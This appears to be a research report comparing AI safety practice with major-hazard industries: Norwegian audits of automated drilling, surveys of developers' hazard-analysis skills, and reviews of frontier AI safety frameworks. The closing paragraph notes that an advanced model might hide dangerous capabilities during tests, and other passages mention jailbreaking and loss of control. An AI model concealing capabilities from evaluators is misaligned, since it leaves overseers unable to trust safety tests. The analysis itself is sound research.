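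Transocean had not ensured that the rig's crew knew the particular systems on board, and it set no system-specific requirements for temporary staff. The systems had received about 300 software updates and fixes since installation. The companies had mostly assessed the risk within each one, and could not show how they had handled the effect of many updates on operations. The local procedure for the automated systems left out the early kick detection system. The inspectors found six non-conformities, the regulator's term for breaches of the regulations, but praised the workshops in which operating staff had helped design the interface.

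The following spring the regulator audited Askepott, a rig that KCA Deutag ran for Equinor. Equinor had at first treated Novos as an upgrade and began technology qualification two months after signing the purchase contract. It planned to complete a first use before using the system widely. Equinor based "first use" on a June 2019 factory test for the Johan Sverdrup field and on the existence of installation procedures and user manuals. Nobody had used the system at Johan Sverdrup before Equinor extended it to other facilities. Equinor also skipped a planned evaluation on the first three mobile rigs. By the time of the audit, at least eight facilities had Novos, and Equinor had been writing it into drilling contracts since 2018.

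KCA Deutag held a HAZOP in 2019 to identify new hazards from adding Novos to the drilling controls. Its most important recommendation was that the companies work together more closely to clarify responsibilities and phase the system in efficiently. DNV separately found faults in the operator interface. KCA Deutag closed that matter after the supplier promised to fix the faults in later versions. It also cited an analysis by the supplier that it had not seen and could not obtain. This was a poor result, because section 21 of the facilities regulations makes the interface a safety requirement and KCA Deutag has to assess what its supplier tells it.

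Askepott is also the best evidence for Lootz's criticism of human monitoring. The companies expected drillers to watch the automation and take over when necessary. Drillers told the inspectors that the system sometimes did unexpected things and that some drillers had lost their "feel" for the well. When in doubt they switched to manual control, but the risk assessments and HAZOPs did not cover the risk of switching. Some added applications could not use the Novos alarm system, so drillers relied on a phone call from shore to learn of faults in them. The crew's training set no required skill level, and the inspectors concluded that people on board knew little about the risks of automation.

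The audit found seven non-conformities. In June 2022 the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, and to show through qualification that it could meet the regulations. Three meetings followed in 2023, and the regulator asked several times for clearer criteria. It then learned from other work that more rigs were getting the system. Equinor confirmed this at a meeting in September 2025 and said it had chosen to keep Novos at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", so the qualification had not changed since 2022.

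On 19 December 2025 Havtil (2025) called the spread of Novos to additional facilities a serious breach and issued a new order. The order required Equinor to complete the demonstration by 1 June 2026, and before using Novos on any further facilities. It did not require Equinor to switch the system off where it was already running. Havtil (2025) wrote in its letter that the company had three weeks to appeal and that the Ministry of Energy would decide the case. The notice of the order does not give an outcome.

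Equinor had been discussing this requirement with the regulator for more than three years by the time of the second order, so unfamiliarity with the rules cannot explain that order. The case is better evidence that a company can know a rule and still not follow it.

Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) reports that Equinor monitors more than 700 rotating machines with AI and says this has made operations safer and steadier. The article also covers the Novos order but includes no reply to it from Equinor. The maintenance claim may well be true, but it concerns a different use of AI from the one in the order. After the Enabler audit, Equinor did tell the regulator that it had taken measures to follow up the problems with all its contracted vessel owners.

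### Vår Energi's reliance on its suppliers

Inspectors audited Vår Energi, another operator on the Norwegian shelf, from 10 to 12 December 2025, a week before the second Novos order. They reviewed documents and interviewed three managers involved in drilling and new technology, so this audit comes closest to testing what leaders at an oil company know.

Vår Energi had no process for technology qualification. It had recognised during 2025 that it needed one but had not started the work. It considered Novos and Drilltronics proven because the industry had used them since 2017, and it relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere. Equinor still rated Novos as ready for first use. A buyer that treats other companies' use of a product as proof may therefore be relying on companies that have not finished qualifying it themselves.

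Vår Energi had decided that three other drilling technologies did need qualification. It had no process for qualifying them, so it used its general procedure for managing changes. Havtil found this procedure unsuitable for setting qualification criteria, either for a single technology or for several working together. The company said it followed DNV-RP-A203, but it could not produce the kind of criteria the guide describes. The acceptance criteria it did show were general aims. Its risk assessments for new technology also did not show the major-accident risk clearly, although its own procedures referred to a standard on that subject.

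The managers therefore knew which guide applied and had correctly judged that some of their systems needed qualification. But they lacked the working knowledge, or perhaps the staff and time, to design tests that a system could fail. Havtil had also discussed the difficulties of automated drilling with the company at a 2024 meeting.

Inspectors recorded three non-conformities, on technology qualification, analyses and the handling of non-conformities. On 5 February 2026 Havtil (2026) ordered Vår Energi to prepare criteria that represent the real conditions of use, and to show that its automated drilling technologies meet the requirements before using them. The company had two weeks to present a binding plan.

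### Aker BP's control room for Yggdrasil

The Yggdrasil development includes three new offshore platforms, two of them normally without crew, which Aker BP plans to run from a control room on land. Two operators there will eventually monitor and control the whole area. Havtil audited the project from 26 to 29 May 2026, before production started.

Aker BP had identified about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for well operations. An operator can start a sequence with one button. The company's engineers tried individual sequences in a simulator, which the inspectors considered useful for finding errors early. But most of the design criteria existed only as spoken explanations, and the company had not assessed whether the digital systems needed qualification as new technology. Havtil (2026) also pointed out that the company had not tested how operators would cope with several sequences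 running at once.

Testing every combination is not realistic, because 1,800 sequences make about 1.6 million possible pairs, and combinations of three add many more. Most of those pairs will never occur, but someone has to decide, in written criteria, which ones matter and what an operator must be able to do when they happen. A 2025 workload study had already identified high workload in the control room as a risk, even though it assumed that the new digital tools would work as intended.

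Aker BP had a better answer on another part of barrier management. It told the inspectors that it had kept its process shutdown functions independent of ordinary process control, a separation that Lootz's newcomers might overlook. So the same project could apply a traditional safety principle to its hardware but fail to qualify how people would work with its software. The audit found four non-conformities, including one on the emergency disconnect function, and Havtil (2026) asked for a reply by 31 August.

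The weakness in qualification predates these cases. Offshore's *PSA audits North Sea Valhall drilling automation measures* (2020) reports that the regulator audited drilling automation at the Valhall field and found no new non-conformities, but asked for documented criteria for qualifying new technology.

### Why the incident record is empty

Accidents and near misses would normally show whether poor qualification leads to harm. Lootz said in the 2025 interview that companies had reported no AI-related incidents to Havtil, and that Havtil had not seen systematic reporting inside the companies either. Nobody had developed criteria for what counts as an AI-related incident.

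Without criteria for what to record, the absence of reports is almost no guide to how often AI contributes to problems. Suppose a model recommends mud that is too light, a kick follows, and the crew brings it under control. The company might record a well-control incident caused by the wrong mud weight and never mention the model. If the driller notices the bad advice and ignores it, there may be no record at all. Drillers described unexpected actions on Askepott, which shows that operators can notice such events. A company would still need to decide which events to record, and whether to group faults in ordinary automation with errors by a learned model.

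The gap also limits what anyone can conclude about competence. With good incident data, Havtil could check whether projects run by developers new to the industry have more failures than others. For now, it can only observe that these developers skip steps that have proved important with other technology.

### What the inspections can and cannot measure

Inspectors can ask for documents that a company would never publish, and interview the people who use a system. Companies receive the findings and can appeal against orders. This makes the accounts of Askepott and Vår Energi far more reliable than a general impression from meetings. They are also more specific, because inspectors must tie each non-conformity to a regulation and give the grounds for it.

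But Havtil gives priority to the areas with the greatest risk, according to the main report of a user survey it published (Havtil, 2025), so the companies it audits are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 projects lack proper qualification, and inspectors are three times as likely to pick one of these as one of the others. About 43% of the projects they visit would then lack it, more than twice the true share. The audits also overlap. Novos features in both the Equinor and Vår Energi cases, so the findings are partly about how companies handled one product.

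Lootz doesn't say how many developers she means either, and neither she nor Bergh says how many they have met. Havtil published 142 audit reports in 2025 and issued 27 orders, up from 10 the year before, but these totals cover everything from chemical exposure to work at height, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for AI. There is also no comparison group. Companies might qualify new pumps or valves just as badly. If so, the problem would be qualification in general and have little to do with the developers' backgrounds.

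The audits also leave largely untested the central claim that AI developers lack knowledge of barriers. Inspectors recorded non-conformities against Equinor, Vår Energi, Aker BP and the rig owners, which are duty holders with long experience of major hazards. The inspectors did not examine what programmers at NOV or Sekal knew about barriers, so the claim rests on the informed judgement of Havtil's specialists rather than on measurement. There is much stronger evidence that experienced operators have put automated systems into use, or prepared to, without setting the criteria that the law requires.

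All of this evidence comes from one regulator, Havtil, and covers only Norway's petroleum industry. British chemical and nuclear inspectors, or aviation and rail authorities, deal with other suppliers under other rules, so the Norwegian audits cannot show what they would find. Havtil's own assessment is mixed. In its annual report for 2025, its director, Sigve Knudsen, wrote that the industry is maturing in its responsible use of AI, although he gave no figures for that either.

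## What surveys and interviews show

Researchers outside Havtil have surveyed and interviewed AI developers and deployers. They have reached people a safety inspector would rarely meet, including programmers at ordinary software companies. But their results depend on people's own accounts of their work.

### How deployers describe their AI

Between August and November 2024, Britain's HSE invited people in the industries it regulates to describe how they used AI. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) combines their answers with examples from HSE's own staff, for a total of 247 use cases in 14 sectors. Logistics and transport, construction and manufacturing had the most, and chemicals also had many.

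The largest specific category, at 25.1% of cases, was writing health and safety documents such as risk assessments and method statements. Some other uses relate more closely to major hazards. Respondents described generative AI that helps with HAZOP studies and with calculating which parts of a plant could contain an explosive atmosphere. Other models set fill limits in process plants and monitor for overpressure.

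One company reported that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. Managers checked every document, and the company did not use the model for high-risk operations. But its entry in the database has "N/A" under assurance, the field for audits, standards and performance tests, so the entry gives no basis for the 90% figure. Other respondents were better prepared. Some kept a separate safety system without AI as a backup, and some cited ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI.

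Chambers and colleagues also looked at which type of AI each case involved. The answer was "don't know" in 6 to 11% of cases, depending on the broad theme, and in 23.5% of computer vision cases. The researchers suggest that many buyers may not understand the technology inside the products they buy.

The figures support that only weakly. Computer vision made up 10.1% of the 247 cases, or 25, and 23.5% of 25 is about six. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, the true share could be from 11% to 43%. It is also unclear who didn't know. Only 150 of the cases came from the survey, and HSE staff supplied the other 97. None of the seven published survey questions is about the type of technology. A "don't know" might therefore mean that an HSE employee had never learned what a company's system contained, or that a respondent's description was too short to classify.

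Knowing the type of model is a poor measure of whether a deployer knows enough. A site manager can use a warning camera safely without having heard of neural networks, as long as he knows that it misses people in poor light and he has another way to protect them.

The survey has other weaknesses, most of which Chambers and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn, had no time to pilot the questions, and relied on volunteers' accounts of their own systems. The software they used to sort the cases matched human judgement 84 to 87% of the time in a sample of 100. It sorted the cases once into broad categories and once into narrow ones, and the two results are inconsistent. Document writing, incident analysis and training material add up to 33.6% of cases, but the broad category that ought to contain all three has only 25.9%. The 25.1% is best read as a rough share of the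 cases people reported, not as an estimate of how common the practice is in British industry.

Respondents most often named data quality and availability as their main difficulty. They also commonly reported a shortage of people able to develop, deploy and maintain AI. *Understanding the next era of digital resilience starts here* (Sphera, 2025) reports a similar shortage. Sphera, which sells safety software and consulting, surveyed 300 senior process safety professionals in six countries, all at organisations with annual turnover above $500 million. Of these, 42% were using AI or planning to, and one in three organisations lacked in-house AI expertise. Half of the respondents cited gaps in training and competency more generally.

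Sphera has a commercial interest in these results. For example, it reports that 52% of companies using outside providers for process safety management use AI, compared with 29% of those that manage safety in-house. Sphera is such a provider, and a larger budget could explain both the outside help and the AI. The one-in-three figure less obviously serves Sphera's interest, and it matters because a duty holder has to be able to question its supplier. But it does not show that the other two thirds have anyone who could question a supplier well.

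AI use is growing in the industries where ignorance of major-hazard risk and regulation could do the most damage. *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,053 American safety leaders and professionals that Wolters Kluwer, a software seller, ran with the National Safety Council. The energy and chemicals sector and the oil and gas sector were among the leading adopters of AI for environment, health and safety work.

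### Developers' first look at hazard analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The practitioners worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and the interviewer first asked how they assessed these risks. She then introduced FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and STPA, using a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each. Participants discussed each method for ten minutes and talked through how they would apply it to a system they had already assessed.

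None of the 30 people had expertise in safety or reliability engineering, although assessing risk was part of their job. This gives some support to Bergh's claim, but the group was unusual. Only two were engineers, and the rest were researchers, advisers and managers. They dealt with harms such as discrimination, which process safety specialists do not normally handle.

Interviewees liked both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Their own assessments varied from project to project, and they wanted an ordered procedure. Several recognised FMEA as similar to exercises they already did. STPA was less familiar, but they valued that it starts from possible losses and the people affected, and that it places the model within a larger system.

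But they found that FMEA told them little about how people would use a product. Both methods also seemed hard to apply to a large language model, which has no single use and therefore no obvious list of functions. STPA requires a model of the entire system, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get machine-learning teams to write one down.

Pressure to launch quickly was another obstacle. Companies judged product teams by their launches, so a lengthy assessment looked like a delay. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product against hostile inputs. A product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

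A first impression after a short introduction cannot show whether someone could carry out an FMEA, which has details that a beginner can easily get wrong. Analysts usually rank failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The summary by Rismani and colleagues reverses the last scale and gives the highest score to the failures most likely to be detected. Taken literally, it would give a failure with severity 8 and likelihood 3 a score of 240 if an alarm always caught it and 24 if nothing did, so a team would work on the detectable failure first. This is probably a wording mistake, but a newcomer might not notice it.

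For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed a smaller group of people closer to engineering. They approached 37 people and spoke to eight, including the safety lead of a large autonomous vehicle company. Participants said that formal hazard analysis happened mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped it because it seemed slow and they were unsure how to do it well.

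One participant had developed a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another participant said analysts had to start again as soon as they finished. If an analysis takes three weeks and the team releases new software every week, the finished analysis describes a version three releases old. The team would have to slow its releases, or find a reliable way to identify the changes that affect a hazard and review only those.

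Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, still described FMEA and STPA as rarely adopted for products that contain machine learning. They attributed this to the time the methods take and their dependence on highly experienced safety engineers. They were proposing a way to automate part of the work, so their statement about adoption is an informed description of the field, not a new count.

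### High awareness and uneven practice

Many developers now build products on models that somebody else trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied how these developers deal with possible failures. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more, and compared the answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

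The developers were well aware that AI can fail. In the survey, 97% rated the content of the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important, and every listed concern averaged more than 4.2 out of 5. They acted less systematically, especially at the start of a project. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 mentioned testing for failures, but only five mentioned studying a model's known risks. Three mentioned examining the contents of datasets, and three mentioned working out who would use the software and what could harm them. Half relied on outside companies to follow good practice.

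The evidence that developers neglect this early work is weaker than the sample of 86 suggests, because it comes from 16 interviews. Gao and colleagues kept the survey short by asking only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded the early steps. A developer who did not mention a step in an hour-long interview may still carry it out.

Asked about AI safety in the interviews, developers at ordinary software companies talked about offensive answers, leaked personal data, invented facts and users who trick a model into ignoring its rules. When they moved on to subjects such as superintelligence, the interviewer brought them back to concrete technical failures. The study therefore reveals little about how these developers think about rare and severe harm.

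Gao and colleagues deliberately set aside strictly safety-critical fields, where the law already requires more safety engineering. Only two of the 16 interviewees and about 9% of the survey respondents described a safety-critical system. The findings therefore better describe a software company entering the industrial market than a supplier with decades of experience in process control.

Developers gave their lowest importance score to irresponsible or unintended use of their software, yet such use figured in 30.9% of the incidents. The incidents include only those that somebody noticed and submitted, so the percentage is not a rate of harm. The contrast, which is also relevant to frontier models, suggests that developers pay more attention to what a model produces than to what people do with it.

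### What developers say they know about the EU AI Act

Six of the 16 interviewees had trouble interpreting policies on risk management. Researchers have since asked more specific questions about the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of 15 professionals on their readiness for the Act. Eleven (73%) were working on projects that the Act affects, and five worked in high-risk contexts. Even if the researchers had chosen respondents at random, the sample is so small that the share in a wider population could be anywhere from 45% to 92%. Working on an affected project also does not show that someone can explain what the Act requires.

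*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) reports interviewees' ratings of their own familiarity with the Act on a five-step scale from low to high. Interviewees may have interpreted the scale differently, and someone who has read only a summary may not realise how much it leaves out. Interviewers also asked about other survey answers, in which participants had rated a set of guidelines. A similar follow-up could check familiarity, for example by describing a product and asking which duties apply to it.

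*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the EU AI Act. Software tools can now assess whether a system complies, based on the developer's description of it or answers to a questionnaire. These assessments depend on what the developer reports, so they can miss hazards the developer hasn't noticed.

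Much of Bergh's concern would remain even if developers knew the AI Act thoroughly. The kick detector's developers would also need to know the petroleum regulations, and a supplier to a British chemical site would need to know COMAH.

### Safety staff who do not understand machine learning

A plant operator can employ excellent process safety engineers who cannot judge a machine-learning model. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports an early survey of 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry, 14 in aerospace, and five each in rail and the process industry. Eight said they had no knowledge of machine learning, 25 said they had a basic awareness, and 16 said they could build something with it, alone or with guidance. Nobody claimed to be an expert. Twenty-nine reported that their organisations found it particularly difficult to check features based on machine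 learning.

If the 49 respondents had been a random sample, the absence of experts among them would put the share in the wider group below about 6%. But they were not, and a competent engineer may be reluctant to call herself an expert. The survey also predates today's generative AI by several years, and many safety engineers have probably learned much since, so it is weaker evidence of what the profession knows now.

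This lack of knowledge can cause errors in a hazard analysis. An engineer analysing a pressure sensor might list familiar failures, such as a reading stuck high or low, or no signal. If she uses the same list for a learned model, she will miss the case where the model gives a plausible but wrong estimate for one unusual combination of inputs. She might also treat 99% recall as a 1% probability of failure. Or she might reject a useful advisory tool because nobody can trace its output to a written rule, even though a wrong answer would do no harm.

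Participants told Martelaro and colleagues that people who carry out hazard analyses may not understand how the algorithms work, and may be unable to divide the system into parts to find the source of a fault. One systems engineer complained that other engineers held back details because they did not consider the safety team "technical enough". This leaves a safety team little chance to learn. Another participant said that colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards because his job title did not include "AI". Lootz described a similar lack of contact between safety experts and development teams in Norway.

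Some of the ignorance is at management level. Respondents to the HSE survey said that some companies were too cautious about AI while others overestimated what it can do. According to Sphera's (2025) summary of its survey results, 49% of respondents saw a gap between boardroom policy and front-line reality, but that answer concerns process safety as a whole and doesn't show that boards misunderstand AI.

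Safety engineers and data scientists depend on each other most when they decide what a model must learn. A safety engineer knows which rare conditions could lead to an accident, and a data scientist knows what examples the model would need to recognise them. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) drew on interviews with a functional safety manager, data scientists and staff at a large car maker, among others. A runtime monitor is a check that runs while the model is in use, for instance to detect unfamiliar inputs. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers searched them for common themes. This approach can reveal difficulties that both groups share, but it does not measure how well either understands the other's work.

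### Why awareness is not competence

People's own accounts are good evidence of the obstacles they meet. If a product manager says her company has no time for hazard analysis, she is probably right, and no written test would have revealed it. Her account is also fairly good evidence of whether she has heard of a method, but much weaker evidence of whether she could use it correctly.

Survey respondents can't report that they lack a skill they don't know exists. A software developer and a process safety engineer can both answer yes when asked whether they assess risk, but the developer may mean testing for offensive answers, while the engineer would mean searching for the causes of an explosion. Questions about how important a topic is are even less informative, because hardly anyone will say that data quality or privacy doesn't matter.

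The people who agree to take part are probably not typical either. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 13 attended an interview. Developers who spend an hour discussing failures probably care about them more than most, so awareness may be lower among developers in general. Companies with the most to hide may also be the hardest to study. Martelaro and colleagues suspected that fear of liability kept some people away, and two of their eight participants asked to see the questions in advance.

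None of these surveys or interviews tested competence by giving participants a design and asking them to find its hazards. Researchers could do this by giving AI developers and process safety engineers the same description of the kick detector, with several faults planted in it. One fault might be a manual override that runs on the same hardware as the model. Another might be a test set of 300 segments cut from only 12 kicks. The safety engineers would probably be better at finding the first fault, and the developers the second. Some participants could work in mixed pairs, to test whether they find the faults that each group tends to miss alone.

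Such a test could be small. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other spotted a particular fault, about 42 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if invitations led to interviews at the same rate as Gao and colleagues' did, researchers would have to contact more than 2,000 developers to recruit 42, so they would probably need help from employers or a regulator.

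## How AI companies' safety documents compare with practice in other industries

Few outsiders can watch a frontier AI company's safety staff at work, so researchers mostly judge these companies by what they publish. The central document is the frontier safety framework, a policy that describes which severe risks a company tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a particular model.

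### How reviewers score a policy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria derived from risk-management practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept in each area. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

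The twelve companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%. That figure is probably a little low, because their maximum for risk analysis, 28%, is the same as OpenAI's score in that category, even though Meta scored higher than OpenAI on one part of it.

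The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which include incidents, research and whistleblower protection as well as policies. Seven experts graded the companies using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | SaferAI study, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | AI Safety Index, overall |
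|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two scorecards are not independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks grade. The Institute's experts did only the grading themselves, and they graded newer documents than Stelling and colleagues, who scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

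Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, which came last in the Index, complained that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models. The complaint has some merit, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot monitor how people use it. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as it promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

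A larger problem with both exercises is that nobody has scored an oil company or an airline in the same way. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A European chemical company sends its safety report to the authority, so its public policy might also do badly against 65 criteria. The scores therefore measure how far AI companies are from good practice on paper, and the companies may be closer to what the average plant does.

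### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written by Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing the technology's benefits against its potential harm. Developers must then demonstrate that their products are safe enough, and government or third-party inspectors check this at the start and again later. AI companies mostly govern themselves. They check their models for loosely defined conditions and, if they find one, may respond in a loosely defined way.

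The law has since become stricter, though it has not closed this gap. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, so each company in effect writes the standard that the state enforces. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that almost no company explained how it chose the level of risk it would accept, or had sought outside views on that level.

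OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's May 2025 policy let each company judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors do. A British duty holder could not defend its safeguards on that basis.

Among older industries, Norway's oil industry differs less from AI because its companies write some acceptance criteria themselves. But when Vår Energi produced only general aims, inspectors could reject them and order the company to improve them.

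### Capability in place of risk

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm, while most AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But Stelling and colleagues point out that the company does not make clear how likely such harm must be to count as unacceptable. Aviation regulators do set a maximum acceptable probability for catastrophic failures.

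None of the twelve policies combined severity and probability in this way, and none set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact.

xAI seems to have included such a limit once and then dropped it. In scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, xAI received 57% for setting a risk tolerance, including partial credit for multiplying severity by probability. xAI replaced its draft with a final policy in August, and Stelling and colleagues gave that version 13%. If the change in score reflects the change in text, the omission was a choice and says little about what xAI's staff knew.

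*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part method for estimating the risk that an AI system's capabilities pose, with a capability score as only one input. Scenario building maps each step from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns likelihoods to the steps and a severity to the outcome.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model to attack water companies. One in ten gets past the model's safeguards, and for one in 20 of those, the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the kind the method requires:

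20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years.

A hacking benchmark is relevant mainly to the last probability, and only indirectly. The number of groups and the strength of the safeguards matter just as much. A company could estimate the last probability directly by running an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model. The Future of Life Institute found no such trials for the flagship models in its 2026 Index.

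The steps may also depend on each other, as two barriers on a rig do when they share a sensor. Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to overlook this. The calculation above assumes that each group has to find its own way past the safeguards. If instead, one year in ten, one group publishes a method that gets all 20 past them, the average remains 0.1 attacks a year. But the chance of three or more successful attacks in the same year rises from about 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 130.

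Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would build these models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. They leave the choice of limit to policymakers. They also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. One such guarantee is the rule that no single failure may cause an airliner catastrophe. AI developers can rarely offer guarantees like this because they cannot trace a model's behaviour to a design.

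### Finding hazards that are not yet on the list

AI companies tend to start from a short list of hazards, whereas a team doing a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) does not assume that it already knows every hazard. Nine of the twelve policies covered two to four risk areas, usually some combination of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over the model. Few companies explained why they had left out other risks.

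No policy committed its company to a process for discovering new categories of risk through open-ended testing, and all twelve scored between 0 and 10% on this. Meta came closest, since another part of its policy included workshops and threat-modelling exercises that might reveal new risks, but it did not specify how often they would take place. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to follow a structured process for identifying risks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

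Some of the companies' safety policies contain parts of a hazard analysis. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, much like the three scores in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). xAI lists five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta maps causal pathways to the catastrophes it wants to prevent. Staff at these companies evidently know some of the methods. But NVIDIA does not appear to apply its scores to scenarios, and Meta and xAI do not assign probabilities to their scenarios.

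### Who checks before release

The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some companies pay outsiders to test their models, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that its employees had been using a model widely before outside testers finished testing it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve safety policies included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Seven scored zero on internal audit. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve its compliance without checking whether the safeguards worked.

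Not all older industries require prior approval either. American chemical plants do not need it, but inspectors can demand to see the hazard analysis afterwards.

### What the companies' documents do contain

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an early SaferAI critique, pointed out that the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly refer to the risk-management literature. By 2026 their vocabulary was much closer to it. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, assesses the initial risk, mitigates it, assesses the remaining risk and then decides whether to accept it. Its process also includes safety cases. Anthropic's policy provides for recurring risk reports, executive approval and external review. OpenAI has added a governance framework written in more legal terms.

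System cards and other test reports contain more technical evidence than the policies. The leading companies test versions of their models without the usual refusals and with extra software tools to find out what a capable attacker might achieve. This is like a plant engineer assuming that a barrier has already failed. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with the broadest risk assessment and Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models pursue hidden aims. It also credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company.

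These improvements suggest that the leading laboratories know something about risk management. The Index's reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds from all three companies, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without executive approval. The strongest documents come from a few companies, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had published no framework.

### Do the older methods transfer?

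The case for adopting these methods rests on the record of the industries that use them. Touzet and colleagues credit risk management with dramatic safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but they call risk modelling only part of the explanation. These industries also improved their equipment and learned from many accidents, and it is hard to separate the effects of each. A company can also have a method and use it badly, as the hazard assessments at Macondo showed.

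Sceptics answer that AI has no failure-rate data. Nuclear engineers also lacked a long record of meltdowns, so they estimated the probability of one by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and human actions. AI developers cannot do the same, because a neural network does not consist of parts with known failure rates. They can ask experts for estimates, but the answers may look more precise than they are. Estimation is also harder because attackers can try thousands of prompts until one works, a problem that does not arise when detecting gas in a well.

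A second objection is that nobody has a settled theory of AI's hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) agrees that there is no stable scientific consensus, and adds that existing standards address narrower kinds of AI. The objection is strongest for loss of control, where researchers disagree about how the harm would come about. The twelve policies had a median score of only 6% on measures against loss of control. Misuse is easier to analyse, because much of the path to harm lies outside the model, in steps that specialists already understand, such as obtaining materials or entering a network. Despite the lack of consensus, the paper also criticises frontier companies for practices that often conflict with established risk management.

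AI also has no fixed design. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and users can add tools that increase its abilities. Chemical plants have a smaller version of this problem and handle it by reviewing each change. Some AI companies have similar rules. Naver's policy calls for a new evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft promises one at least every six months. These rules work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can modify after release.

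Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced model might conceal dangerous capabilities during a test. Refineries have no close parallel to this problem, because a valve can't deliberately hide a fault during a pressure test. If models can do this, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, and developers need more safeguards that do not depend on those results.

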